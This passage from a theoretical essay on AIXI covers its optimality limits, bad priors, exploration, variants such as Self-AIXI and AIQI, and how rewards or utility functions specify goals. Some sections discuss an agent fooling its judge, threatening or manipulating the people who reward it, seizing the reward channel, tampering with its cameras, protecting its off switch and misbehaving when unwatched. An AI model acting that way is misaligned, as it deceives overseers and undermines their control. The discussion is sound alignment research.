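The sum is the expected return of π in the mixture. AIXI maximises this expected return, so it gets the highest possible score, provided the measure and the agent use the same universal machine and treat later rewards the same way. This follows from AIXI's definition, so it doesn't show that AIXI would do well in any particular world.

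Hutter's main statement in 2003, "We expect AIXI to be universally optimal", is a claim rather than a theorem. One obstacle is that no agent can do well in every environment. Hutter imagines two environments where the first action leads either to "heaven", where every later reward is 1, or to "hell", where every later reward is 0. The action that leads to heaven in one leads to hell in the other. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't be sure of choosing correctly, and it can't undo a wrong choice.

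Hutter proved more modest results. AIXI's predictions converge to the truth along the path it takes, so it learns the consequences of the actions it takes but not necessarily of those it never tries. AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one.

He also proved that if some policy learns to act optimally in every environment in a narrower class, a Bayesian agent that spreads its prior over that class will learn to do so too. The class of all computable environments doesn't meet this condition, because it includes cases like heaven and hell. Classes in which every mistake is recoverable can meet it, but usually only if the agent looks further and further ahead as it ages. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues concede in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) that there may be no widely recognised class that meets it under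 ordinary discounting with a fixed γ.

Hutter also conjectured that AIXI would act optimally on average in the long run in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that in some environments AIXI eventually stops exploring, much as it does in the left-or-right example when B starts at 5%.

### What a bad prior can do

The starting weights depend on the choice of universal machine. For a predictor, a bad choice adds only a fixed number of mistakes, but *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that it can leave AIXI with almost none of the reward it could have earned.

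Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. It starts with any computable policy, such as "always go left", and defines an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. The prior puts most of its weight on this environment and a little on the ordinary mixture. Every computable environment still has some weight, so this is a legitimate universal prior.

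Suppose the punishing environment has about 91% of the weight and the ordinary mixture has 9%. A deviation can earn reward only in the ordinary mixture, where the best possible return is 1, so its expected return is at most 0.09. If AIXI expects more than 0.1 from going left, it goes left. As long as it does so, the two hypotheses make identical predictions, so experience never changes their weights. AIXI deviates only if it comes to expect almost no reward from going left.

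Leike and Hutter give an example in which AIXI does worse than random guessing. The task gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, and the prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets every third bit right. AIXI follows that policy and gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get half. Such a prior doesn't affect an agent that maximizes only its next reward, because the threatened punishment would come later.

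Dogmatic priors can't yet be ruled out as unnatural, because nobody has found a convincing definition of a natural universal machine. Leike and Hutter considered requiring that the chosen machine and some reference machine can each imitate the other with a short program, but a dogmatic machine can meet this requirement. The one in the example above needs only four extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine. For the ordinary machine to imitate the dogmatic one, the program has to describe the ordinary machine, the prescribed policy and the threshold, which can still be short if the policy is as simple as "always go left". The requirement also raises the same problem again, since someone still has to choose the reference machine.

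The Legg-Hutter measure has the same weakness, since it uses the same weights. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on a measure that uses a different machine. Conversely, for any computable policy, even doing nothing, there is a machine that gives it almost the highest possible score. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence, meaning that agents can be compared only after someone has chosen a machine.

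Pareto optimality doesn't help distinguish AIXI from other policies, because every policy is Pareto optimal, even one that always goes left. If a rival seems to dominate a policy, the two must choose different actions after some history. There is a computable environment that produces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the original policy's action and 0 forever if it takes any other. The rival does worse in that environment, so it doesn't dominate the original policy.

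These theorems prove that bad priors exist, but they don't show how common such priors are or how AIXI would behave with a prior that a sensible person might choose. They do refute the claim that AIXI is the best agent regardless of its prior. Leike and Hutter point out that any Bayesian learner is vulnerable to the same problem if its hypotheses include environments that react to its actions and its prior can favour the wrong ones.

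### Why no deterministic agent always ends up optimal

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, investigated how far any exploration rule could fix these problems. They call a policy strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment of a class, the gap between its value and the best possible value shrinks to zero. For a weakly asymptotically optimal policy, only the average of the gap over time has to shrink to zero, so the policy may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current situation. An agent trapped where rewards are permanently low therefore counts as optimal, since no policy could do better from there.

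Their central theorem is that, for any computable discount function, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. Two environments with a discount factor of 0.9 illustrate the proof. In the first, "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0. Each "down" loses a tenth of the best possible value, so an agent whose shortfall from that value shrinks to zero must stop choosing "down" for good at some step T. The second environment is identical until T, but afterward every "down" gives a reward of 1. A deterministic agent that never chooses "down" after T in the first environment receives the same percepts in the second, so it behaves the same way there. It keeps choosing "up" forever and gets half the reward it could.

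With other discount functions, a single "down" may barely reduce the agent's discounted reward, so Lattimore and Hutter's general proof uses long runs of "down". In both cases, an agent has to stop exploring to become fully optimal, and once it stops, the world can change without the agent noticing.

Weak asymptotic optimality is possible with ordinary discounting. Lattimore and Hutter construct an agent that usually acts on the first hypothesis in its list that fits the history. At each step t, it also has a 1/t chance of starting a burst of about log t random actions. The bursts become rarer, so they reduce average performance less and less, but they also become longer, so the agent eventually tests plans of any length. Lattimore and Hutter also give a discount function under which the planning horizon grows in proportion to the agent's age. No deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically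 optimal under this function, because exploring enough would lower its average performance too much.

An agent that makes random choices can avoid the stronger theorem, because the proof depends on a step T after which the agent is certain never to choose "down" again. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the result for deterministic policies and notes that several agents achieve some form of asymptotic optimality. One approach is Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to the current weights and follows the best plan under that hypothesis for a while.

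It isn't clear that anyone should want such an agent. BayesExp, which adds exploration to AIXI, has to take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Catt and colleagues cite a proof that agents meeting these standards are certain to die eventually. AIXI can be too cautious to discover something valuable, but an agent that is guaranteed to discover it will also try every dangerous action. A reward signal alone doesn't determine how much of this risk is acceptable.

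### Self-AIXI

AIXI plans by searching through every future action and percept until the end of its life, and repeats the search at each step. Catt and colleagues asked whether learning could replace the search. Their agent, Self-AIXI, keeps AIXI's mixture of environments and adds a mixture of policies as a model of its own behaviour. After every step, it gives more weight to the policies that predicted what it just did. For each possible action, it estimates the return from taking that action now and then behaving as its self-model predicts, and it takes the action with the highest estimate.

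The self-model affects exploration. In the left-or-right example with five steps to live, suppose Self-AIXI predicts that it will go left on all later steps, whatever happens. Trying right first is then worth only 0.2 + 4 × 0.5 = 2.2, less than the 2.5 for always going left, because the agent doesn't expect to use what it learns. If it predicts that it will switch to whichever direction gave more reward, the value of trying right first rises to 2.6, which makes it worthwhile. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) suggests that human planning works in a similar way, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will ultimately follow.

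Each choice improves slightly on the predicted behaviour, and the self-model then learns from the improved choice. Catt and colleagues prove that the expected difference between Self-AIXI's value and AIXI's value, both calculated with the mixture of environments, goes to zero. A further theorem extends this to the true environment if the mixture also learns to predict what would happen under AIXI's policy. But AIXI can get stuck because of a bad prior, and in that case the theorems show only that Self-AIXI's performance approaches that of a stuck agent.

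The proof makes the strong assumptions that the mixture of environments includes the true one and that the mixture of policies includes Self-AIXI's own policy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) stresses that the second assumption is crucial. It is also awkward, because Self-AIXI's policy depends on the mixture that must contain it. Researchers call this the grain-of-truth problem.

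Catt and colleagues also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Roughly, this means that its expected shortfall after the worst action it could take must not be much larger than after the action it actually takes (at most about 11% larger when γ = 0.9). They conjecture that this holds outside some exotic cases. Kim and Lee regard such assumptions as unjustified, and repair the result by making Self-AIXI take a random action with a small fixed probability. This agent comes within a small distance of the best possible value in the true environment, and the distance depends on how often it acts at random.

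### AIQI

Kim and Lee's model-free agent, AIQI (Universal AI with Q-Induction), applies Solomonoff's method to returns instead of percepts. For each action, it predicts the return that will follow if it takes that action and then keeps following its current policy. In the left-or-right example, AIQI would have a record of the returns that followed each action and a weighted mixture of rules for continuing that record. It would have no hypotheses about the reward for choosing right under A or B.

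If AIQI counts the next H rewards as an action's return, it learns that return only H steps later, so it can't record returns for its most recent actions. Kim and Lee therefore insert returns into the record only at every Nth step, where N is at least H, and use N separate predictors that start at different points in the cycle. Each predictor then sees only returns that the agent has had time to observe. At each step, AIQI takes the action with the highest predicted return, except that with a small probability τ it picks an action at random. Unlike AIXI, it explores only through these random actions.

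The main theorem is that for any tolerance ε, one can set up AIQI so that its value eventually stays within ε of the best possible value in every environment of the class. Kim and Lee give explicit settings. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, it is enough to explore once in 1,000 steps, round returns to 1,000 levels, count the next 66 rewards and insert returns every 104 steps.

Lattimore and Hutter's argument shows that no deterministic policy, including AIXI, can be guaranteed to stay within ε if ε is below 1/4. AIQI has this guarantee because it never stops exploring entirely. In the environment where "down" begins to pay 1 after step T, an agent with these settings would still choose "down" by chance about once in 2,000 steps and would eventually notice the change, though the guarantee sets no limit on how long this takes. If the reward appeared only after three "downs" in a row, random exploration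 alone would produce that sequence about once in 8 billion steps.

AIQI also depends on a grain of truth. Its predictors must include the true distribution of its own returns, which depends on its policy and therefore on the predictors. To address this, Kim and Lee assume a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult it. The oracle avoids paradoxes by answering some questions at random. With it, the class of predictors can contain the one that describes AIQI. The assumption is standard in this branch of theory, but it is far from anything an engineer could use.

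AIQI is also worse than AIXI at learning from another agent's experience. Suppose it learns from the log of a driver who always scrapes a shelf when taking the short route through the warehouse. AIQI learns that the short route leads to poor returns, which is true for that driver, and may avoid it even if it could drive it without hitting the shelf. AIXI would use the same log to learn how the warehouse works, and then plan its own way through. Kim and Lee prove that for some logs and classes of environments, AIQI doesn't get even close to optimal, although another policy does.

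## How AIXI can be given a goal

AIXI's equation doesn't specify what earns reward, so anyone who wants AIXI to do something has to arrange the percepts so that doing it is rewarded. In 2003, Hutter found such an arrangement for each of four broad classes of task. This is some evidence that a number can convey a goal, because if it couldn't, there should be familiar tasks for which no arrangement works.

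### Four kinds of task as reward maximisation

The simplest task is to predict a sequence of bits. AIXI's action is its guess for the next bit, and the reward is 1 if the guess is right and 0 if wrong. The observation can be empty, because the guess and the reward together reveal the true bit. The guesses don't affect later bits, so there is nothing to explore. An agent that knows the true odds and maximises its next reward predicts as accurately as possible.

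AIXI doesn't know the odds, and Hutter could prove only a weaker result for it. For a sequence whose shortest program is 20 bits long, his bound for a version of AIXI that looks one step ahead is on the order of a million (2²⁰) mistakes, compared with about 20 for Solomonoff's predictor. The bound is larger because his proof guarantees only that each mistake removes at least one program, rather than half of the remaining weight. He suspected that AIXI does about as well as the predictor, since he couldn't construct a sequence on which it did much worse.

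In a game such as chess, the action is a move and the observation is the opponent's reply. The reward is 0 until the game ends, then 1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. An agent that knows the rules and faces a perfect opponent will play minimax, choosing the move with the best worst-case outcome. AIXI has to learn the rules from its rewards, so it needs many games.

Hutter expected AIXI to learn chess in stages, though he argued this informally and did not prove it. AIXI would lose every game at first, often by making illegal moves. If an illegal move loses at once, AIXI would soon learn which moves are legal. It would then learn which positions lead to defeat and try to delay it. Eventually it would win a game by luck, or guess from the symmetry of the game that checkmating the opponent is good. It would then know all the rules and could beat any grandmaster.

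For a game too complex to learn this way, Hutter suggested rewarding individual moves and adjusting the standard so that about half of them count as good. A reward that comes half the time provides one bit of information on average, compared with about 0.08 bits for one that comes once in a hundred attempts.

Function minimisation covers many design problems, such as finding the shortest route through a set of towns, the cheapest way to build a car, or a molecule that tastes like strawberries. The action is a candidate solution, and the reward is minus its length, cost or other score. The observation can repeat the score. One of Hutter's examples is producing paintings that a particular person likes. Nobody can write down the function that scores the paintings without scanning the person's brain, but AIXI only needs the person to judge each one.

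The designer must still decide how to turn scores into rewards. If every candidate earns its own score, AIXI maximises the total and will avoid risky candidates toward the end of its life. Someone looking for a drug wants one excellent molecule, however bad the others are, so they should reward only improvements on the best one so far. Hutter treats getting a good final answer, a good average and a single good answer as different problems.

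The last class is supervised learning. AIXI sees labeled pictures mixed with pictures that have a question mark instead of a label. Its action is to name a label, and it earns a reward of 1 when it correctly labels a picture that has a question mark.

| Task | Action | Observation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a sequence | A guess for the next bit | None needed | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |
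| Playing a game | A move | The opponent's move | 1, 0 or −1 at the end |
| Minimising a function | A candidate | The candidate's score | Minus the score |
| Learning from examples | A label | Labelled examples and questions | 1 if right, 0 if wrong |

In supervised learning, most of the information comes from the observations. AIXI can learn how labels relate to pictures from the examples alone, because a program that uses this relation is a shorter way to reproduce what AIXI has seen. From the rewards, it only has to learn to answer each question mark with the matching label, and that rule is equally short however complicated the labels are. Without examples, AIXI would have to learn the whole relation from rewards. If the relation takes 10,000 bits to describe and each reward carries at most one bit, AIXI would need at least about 10,000 questions.

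Hutter's reductions show that we can use a reward to specify a wide variety of tasks, provided that someone or something can score the result. They don't make any of these tasks easier to compute, and Hutter admits that giving the shortest-route problem to AIXI replaces a hard problem with an uncomputable one.

### Following instructions

Supervised learning suggests how AIXI could take on a goal that nobody has rewarded it for achieving. Suppose AIXI controls the warehouse robot, and each round begins with a request on a screen, such as "put the red box on table 3". A judge gives a reward of 1 if the robot fulfils the request and 0 otherwise. The request is part of the observation, so AIXI's hypotheses can use it to predict the reward.

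Two of these hypotheses are "reward is a coin flip" and "reward follows the request". The second takes a longer program, so suppose it starts with a weight of 2⁻¹⁴ and the coin-flip hypothesis with 2⁻⁶. Whenever the robot fulfils a request and gets its reward, the coin-flip hypothesis loses half its weight, because it gave that reward a probability of one half. The request hypothesis keeps all its weight, because it gave the reward a probability of one. After n such requests, the coin-flip hypothesis has a weight of 2^(−(6+n)) and the request hypothesis still has 2⁻¹⁴.

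| Requests fulfilled and rewarded | Coin-flip hypothesis | Request hypothesis | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2⁻⁶ | 2⁻¹⁴ | Coin flip ahead 256 to 1 |
| 4 | 2⁻¹⁰ | 2⁻¹⁴ | Coin flip ahead 16 to 1 |
| 8 | 2⁻¹⁴ | 2⁻¹⁴ | Tie |
| 9 | 2⁻¹⁵ | 2⁻¹⁴ | Request ahead 2 to 1 |
| 20 | 2⁻²⁶ | 2⁻¹⁴ | Request ahead 4,096 to 1 |

The starting weights are only illustrative, but each extra bit in the longer program always adds one to the number of rewarded requests needed for a tie. An unreliable judge slows the process without stopping it. If the judge is right 95% of the time and the request hypothesis allows for this, the hypothesis gains about 0.71 bits per request on average instead of 1, so the tie comes after about 11 requests instead of 8.

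Suppose the screen now shows "put the green box on table 5", a request AIXI has never seen. The request hypothesis predicts a reward for fulfilling it, so AIXI plans to do so. Once rewards have taught AIXI to follow requests, people can give it a new goal by stating it. This refutes, at least for AIXI, the claim that a reinforcement learner can only be given a goal through training. "Cure this disease" could work in the same way, if AIXI expects the judge to reward a cure and the reward would come soon enough to affect its plans.

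The request hypothesis can be only eight bits longer than the coin-flip hypothesis if AIXI has already learned what the words mean. A program that had to include English from scratch would be much longer. But AIXI can learn a language by observation, as it learns labels. Hutter notes that people can present extra knowledge in the first few steps in almost any format, after which AIXI only has to learn what that knowledge leaves out. Its trainers could show it a library and recordings of people at work before making the first request.

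The robot also has to succeed sometimes to tell the request hypothesis from the shorter hypothesis that the reward is always 0, because a run of failures without reward fits both. Hutter advises starting with simple tasks and building up to complex ones.

The most demanding assumption is that the judge can recognise success. Rewards could depend on whether the request was fulfilled or on whether the judge believes it was. As long as the judge is right, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so no amount of training can distinguish them. Suppose the robot is asked to put a red box on table 3 but puts an orange one there, and in poor light the judge takes it for red and rewards the robot. That reward is evidence against the first hypothesis and is what the second predicts.

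Better lighting would solve the problem for boxes, but if the task were to cure a disease, a drug that merely hid the symptoms might fool the judge. AIXI would choose that drug if it expected the drug to earn the same reward sooner. Hutter warned that sufficiently intelligent agents may manipulate or threaten the people who reward them. They might also seize the reward channel, which theorists have studied as a separate problem.

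### Goals that concern the agent's own body

Requests such as "don't damage yourself" are harder for AIXI, because none of its hypotheses contains AIXI itself. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, has the same difficulty. It considers only programs of up to l bits that run for at most time t per step, and its own computation takes about 2^l times t per step, so it isn't one of them.

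In all of AIXI's hypotheses, its actions come from outside the world. In the standard illustration, an AIXI robot could therefore learn a great deal about anvils and about the computer in its chest without concluding that dropping an anvil on that computer would end its ability to choose.

In *Can AIXI be trained to do anything a human can?*, Stuart Armstrong suggested training AIXI to protect its own computer. A person would lower the reward whenever something dangerous came near the computer, until AIXI became good at keeping danger away. The person would also reward AIXI for protecting or improving a robot that repairs the computer. AIXI would then act as if it valued its own survival, though it would only be guarding an object that affects its reward.

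Armstrong thought that some of this behaviour could arise without a trainer. If a switch turns AIXI off for an hour, AIXI can model this as the universe jumping forward an hour whenever someone presses the switch. It would lose an hour of influence each time, so it would usually try to protect the switch. AIXI can't decide to think less, because thinking isn't one of its actions. But a trainer could install a button that cuts its calculations short and reward AIXI for pressing the button at the right times.

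Armstrong claimed only that this might work, and accepted that it might require a trainer of "unfeasibly large intelligence". One reader objected that AIXI could learn that it is bad for a human to sense danger, rather than that danger itself is bad. It might then remove the human's fear and experiment with nuclear weapons. Another pointed out that training AIXI on a chosen history only changes its prior, and said it would be better to work out the desired prior and build it in.

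Rob Bensinger argues against this kind of training in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue between himself and a fictional defender of AIXI. He objects that training would teach AIXI what its programmers consider deadly, so it would ignore any threat it expected them to miss. It would also learn to fear brief punishments but not a permanent end to all reward, and might jump off a cliff to see whether there was a large reward at the bottom. A punishment big enough to prevent this might dominate everything else AIXI did. AIXI would also notice that punishments come only when someone's hand is near the button, and might jump when nobody was around.

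The unnoticed threat and the unwatched cliff are both cases of a fallible judge, and similar problems would arise with boxes and tables. But a single mistake with the agent's own body can end the training. Bensinger points out that an AIXI meant to cure cancer can learn to stay away from cliffs, but one meant to rescue mountain climbers has to work at the edge and must know which movement would be fatal without ever having made it. Training by reward therefore suits tasks that allow a wide safety margin.

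Bensinger also argued that AIXI would hardly ever expect to die. Suppose the designers added a DEATH symbol to the possible percepts. A program that reproduces AIXI's history and then prints this symbol, which has never appeared before, is longer than one that reproduces the history and continues as usual. Cole Wyeth replies in *Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* that this overlooks programs that print a finite number of percepts and then run forever but print nothing more. AIXI's mixture already includes such programs, and one can interpret them as death.

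On this interpretation, the agent receives no more reward once its history ends. In *Value Under Ignorance*, Wyeth and Hutter illustrate this with a choice between two actions. A safe action gives a reward of 1. A risky action gives 2, but each time there is an even chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The first reward is weighted by one half, and each later reward has half the weight of the one before. Always playing safe is then worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent plays safe without any special training to avoid death.

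That choice depends on the rewards being positive. Subtracting the same amount from every reward normally doesn't change which policy is best. But if we subtract 3 here, so that the safe action gives −2 and the risky one −1, playing safe is worth −2 and taking the risk is worth −1/3. The agent now prefers the risk because death would stop the losses. Hutter and two co-authors had earlier proved that a similar agent whose rewards are never positive will seek death under certain conditions. A designer who wants AIXI to look after itself should therefore reward success instead of punishing failure.

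AIXI still can't learn the risk of death from experience the way it learns other risks. The same work proved that AIXI becomes ever more confident that it will survive on its current path, whatever the true danger, because it has survived so far. It may still believe that other actions are deadly, but only because of its prior and whatever it can infer indirectly. Bensinger was therefore wrong that AIXI's hypotheses leave out death, but right that it has trouble learning what would kill it. People can watch others die and conclude that they are mortal too, but AIXI doesn't draw that conclusion when it watches an anvil crush another robot, because it doesn't regard itself as a robot of the same kind.

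Hutter recognised a practical form of this problem in 2003. A robot may work perfectly until its battery is nearly empty, then stop for good before it has had time to learn about recharging. He concluded that a robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in abilities, as animals have reflexes and human children have years of protection. Wyeth similarly suggests that pain evolved as a fix for the problem in humans, who survived for thousands of years while believing that mind and body were separate.

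### Agents that are part of the world they model

Some theorists have tried to solve the problem by changing AIXI so that its hypotheses can include the agent. In the most direct version, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, the agent uses Solomonoff's method to predict its actions and percepts as a single sequence. This can fail even in a world where the reward always copies the agent's last action, because for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes permanently confident that the next reward will be a copy.

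Wyeth and Hutter prove that rescaling the predicted probabilities to add up to 1 fixes this in environments without chance. They don't know whether this also works in environments with chance. Their negative result also assumes the worst possible actions, which joint AIXI itself might never choose.

Reflective AIXI has stronger results. It uses the same kind of oracle as Kim and Lee's AIQI, and because its hypotheses can also use the oracle, they can describe the agent itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider it an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. One advantage is that an algorithm can approximate it more closely the longer the algorithm runs. But the ideal agent has unlimited computing power, so it isn't clear how it would treat a request to improve its own code.

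In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans and his co-authors replace environments with "universes". Each universe is a hypothesis about both the agent and everything around it, and predicts the agent's actions as well as its percepts. The robot's computer can then be an object like any other, and a hypothesis can predict that the robot will do nothing more after an anvil hits it. Meulemans and his co-authors use a reflective oracle to construct agents whose hypotheses include the true universe, so the agents' predictions converge to the truth.

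These agents still receive their goals through reward, so the difficulty with goals about the agent's own body comes from the boundary AIXI draws between itself and the world, not from reward.

Removing the boundary between agent and environment can also change how an agent acts under the same rewards, because its own choices become evidence about what other agents will do. Suppose two warehouse robots run identical programs and can either help or hinder each other. Each gets a reward of 3 if both help and 1 if both hinder. If only one helps, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. An agent that treats the other robot's choice as fixed will hinder, since hindering earns a higher reward whatever the other does. An embedded agent expects the other robot to choose as it does, so it compares 3 with 1 and helps. A designer who sets rewards for a fleet of identical robots would need to know which way they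 reason.

### Replacing reward with a utility function

Another proposal is to remove the external reward and build the goal into the agent. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, the blogger Anja suggested replacing AIXI's rewards with a function that assigns a value to every possible future history. A reader replied that the problem wasn't that easy, and distinguished such a function from one that measures the state of the outside world.

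Alex Mennen explained the difficulty in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012). Given the chance, an agent whose utility depends only on its inputs would tamper with them so that it observed only good things, instead of trying to make good things happen. Such an agent would therefore still have a reason to tamper with its cameras even if it had no reward channel.

Wyeth and Hutter supply the general theory in *Value Under Ignorance*. Their utility function u gives a number, never below 0, to every history, whether it ends or continues forever. The value of a policy π is

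V(π) = the average of u over all histories that π could produce, weighted by their probability under AIXI's mixture of environments

The agent follows the policy with the highest value. If u adds up the discounted rewards in a history, the agent is ordinary AIXI. u could instead count the parcels visible in the camera images, in which case the percepts wouldn't have to include a reward.

Some utility functions have no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter imagine an agent that receives 1 − 1/t if it takes a certain action for the first time at step t. Acting at step 10 is worth 0.9 and acting at step 100 is worth 0.99, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. Wyeth and Hutter therefore require the utility function to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the distant future can change its value only slightly. They prove that a best policy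 then exists.

Goals that people can state easily may fail this test. Suppose u is 1 if a disease never returns and 0 if it does. However many healthy years have passed, a single new case would reduce u from 1 to 0, so u isn't continuous. A designer could instead use 1 − 0.9^T, where T is the number of years until the disease returns. A relapse after 10 years would give a utility of about 0.65, and one after 50 years about 0.995. This function is continuous, but it penalizes later relapses less, which wasn't part of the original goal.

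The designer also has to decide how much a history is worth if it ends. Wyeth and Hutter point out that a program that stops printing percepts need not represent death. It may have failed to make a prediction, leaving the agent ignorant of what comes next. One cautious rule is to assume the worst possible continuation. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this gives the same values as treating the end as death.

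However, the lowest possible reward in the choice between a safe reward of 1 and a risky reward of 2 is 1, so the cautious rule assumes that the agent keeps receiving 1 per step after the interaction ends. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3 instead of 2/3, so it is better than playing safe. The same rewards therefore produce opposite behaviour under the two interpretations. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing predictions match a real chance of death.

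### Who could write the function

Wyeth regards AIXI's use of reward as "a product of its time", not an essential feature. He accepts that choosing a utility function that matches human values is roughly equivalent to the whole problem of making AI safe for people. He thinks AIXI partly separates this choice from the rest of the design but doesn't make it easier.

Beren Millidge, whom Wyeth and Hutter cite in arguing for agents with adjustable goals, doubts that anyone can write such a function for a complex real-world goal. His example is maximising the number of paperclips in the universe, a goal that takes only a few words to describe. If the function takes camera images as its input, the designers have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like. A function of the current image would also give no credit for paperclips out of view, so the agent would score higher by staring at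 its paperclips than by turning away to make more. Switching to a new type of camera could make the function useless.

The designers could instead define the function on the agent's internal model of the world, which tracks objects that are out of view. But the agent may change how it represents the world as it learns, and a fixed function wouldn't change to match. To avoid this mismatch, the designers would have to understand in advance the concepts that a machine more intelligent than themselves will use.

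Wyeth and Hutter's approach avoids part of this objection. A function of the whole history can give credit for paperclips that the camera recorded an hour ago, so the agent doesn't need to keep looking at them. The function still has to recognise a paperclip from pixels and tell it apart from a photograph of one. For "cure this disease", it would have to recognise healthy patients and honest trial results in any form the agent might encounter. Millidge concedes that he can't prove that such a function is impossible. He also makes an exception for games like chess and Go, where the rules are fixed and winning has an exact definition.

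Millidge concludes that capable agents will need to learn their utility functions from examples that people have scored. Developers already do something similar with reward models. A learned function can improve as people add examples, but it may generalise wrongly to situations unlike those examples. A planner that searches for the highest score will tend to find these errors, since exploiting one is often easier than doing the task.

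His objection is weaker against a reward that comes from a judge. The person who likes certain paintings never has to define a good painting, and a judge who can recognise a cure doesn't have to describe every possible history that contains one. AIXI also relies on something learned, because it has to predict the judge's verdicts when it plans, but it can use each real verdict to correct its predictions. A fixed utility function gets no such correction. But the people in charge have to provide a judge who stays available and hard to fool for as long as the agent is working.

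## Theorems on which goals a reward can express

Hutter showed how to turn four classes of task into rewards, but this doesn't prove that every goal can be expressed as a reward. In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives over time. Unlike "Reward is enough", which claims that pursuing reward would produce intelligence, the hypothesis concerns only goals, so it could be true even if no learner ever became intelligent by pursuing reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the hypothesis among the field's dogmas. Mathematicians can test it once they have defined "goal" and "reward".

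### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, examined Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action. They imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind and has to convey it to a learner, Bob, through a reward. Alice can define the task in three ways:

- **A set of acceptable policies.** Every policy in the set must have a higher expected return than every policy outside it.
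- **A partial ordering of policies.** Alice might call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and leave the rest unranked.
- **A partial ordering of trajectories.** Alice ranks records of states and actions of a fixed length. She might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

Naming only the best policy would give Bob too little information. He wouldn't know, for example, that driving into a fire is worse than standing still.

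Abel and colleagues prove that each kind of task includes some tasks that no Markov reward can express. A simple example is "enter the cold store exactly once". Suppose the warehouse robot passes the door of the cold store twice per shift, and each time it either goes in and comes out or drives on. The state at the door is the same both times, so a Markov reward must assign the same value e to each entry and the same value p to each time the robot drives on.

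| Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|
| Enter, then drive on | e + γp |
| Drive on, then enter | p + γe |
| Enter twice | e + γe |
| Drive on twice | p + γp |

If e is greater than p, entering twice has the highest return. If p is greater than e, never entering does. If they are equal, all four behaviours tie. So no choice of e, p and γ makes both ways of entering once better than entering twice and never entering.

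Abel and colleagues give a similar example with two states, in which the agent must choose a different action in each. Another is "always move in the same direction" on a grid. If a reward makes always going north and always going east both best from every square, a robot that zigzags between north and east does equally well. They also describe a task in which one policy is acceptable and another is not, although the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. A reward's failure to separate these policies matters less, because they produce identical behaviour.

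An experiment tested how common it is for a task to have no Markov reward that expresses it, using random sets of acceptable policies in tiny environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no such reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became more different from each other. People don't choose goals at random, so these results are little evidence of how often a Markov reward would fail to express a real goal.

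### Finding a reward when one exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that finds a Markov reward for a task or establishes that there is none. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows:

1. Calculate how often each acceptable policy visits each state, counting later visits for less. The policy's return is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
2. Do the same for the "fringe", which consists of the policies that differ from an acceptable one by a single action.
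3. Require all acceptable policies to have equal returns and every fringe policy to have a lower one. These requirements are linear equations and inequalities.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for such problems, to find the rewards that separate the two groups by the widest margin. If no positive margin is possible, the task has no Markov reward.

The procedure's running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, provided it can use any real number as a reward. If the reward can take only a few values, the problem becomes NP-hard, which probably makes large cases infeasible.

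They tried the procedure on a small grid with a goal, a fire and a 35% chance of slipping on each move. Only two policies, both very cautious, were acceptable. A Q-learner trained on the resulting reward quickly learned one of them. The usual reward, +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, led to slightly different behaviour.

Alice needs to know a great deal to use this method, including how every action changes the state. She also can't always reuse the resulting reward in another environment. Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

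### Rewards that use the whole history

The cold-store task becomes easy to express if the reward can depend on the history. The designer gives a reward of +1 for the first entry, −1 for the second and 0 for everything else. Without discounting, the total reward is 1 if the robot enters exactly once and 0 otherwise.

This is a case of a general method in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022). The designer assigns a score to every possible history, then gives the change in score as the reward at each step. The rewards add up to the score of the final history, so maximising expected total reward is the same as maximising the expected score. With discounting, the designer can increase later rewards to compensate. At γ = 0.9, the tenth reward has a weight of about 0.39, so it would have to be about 2.6 times as large.

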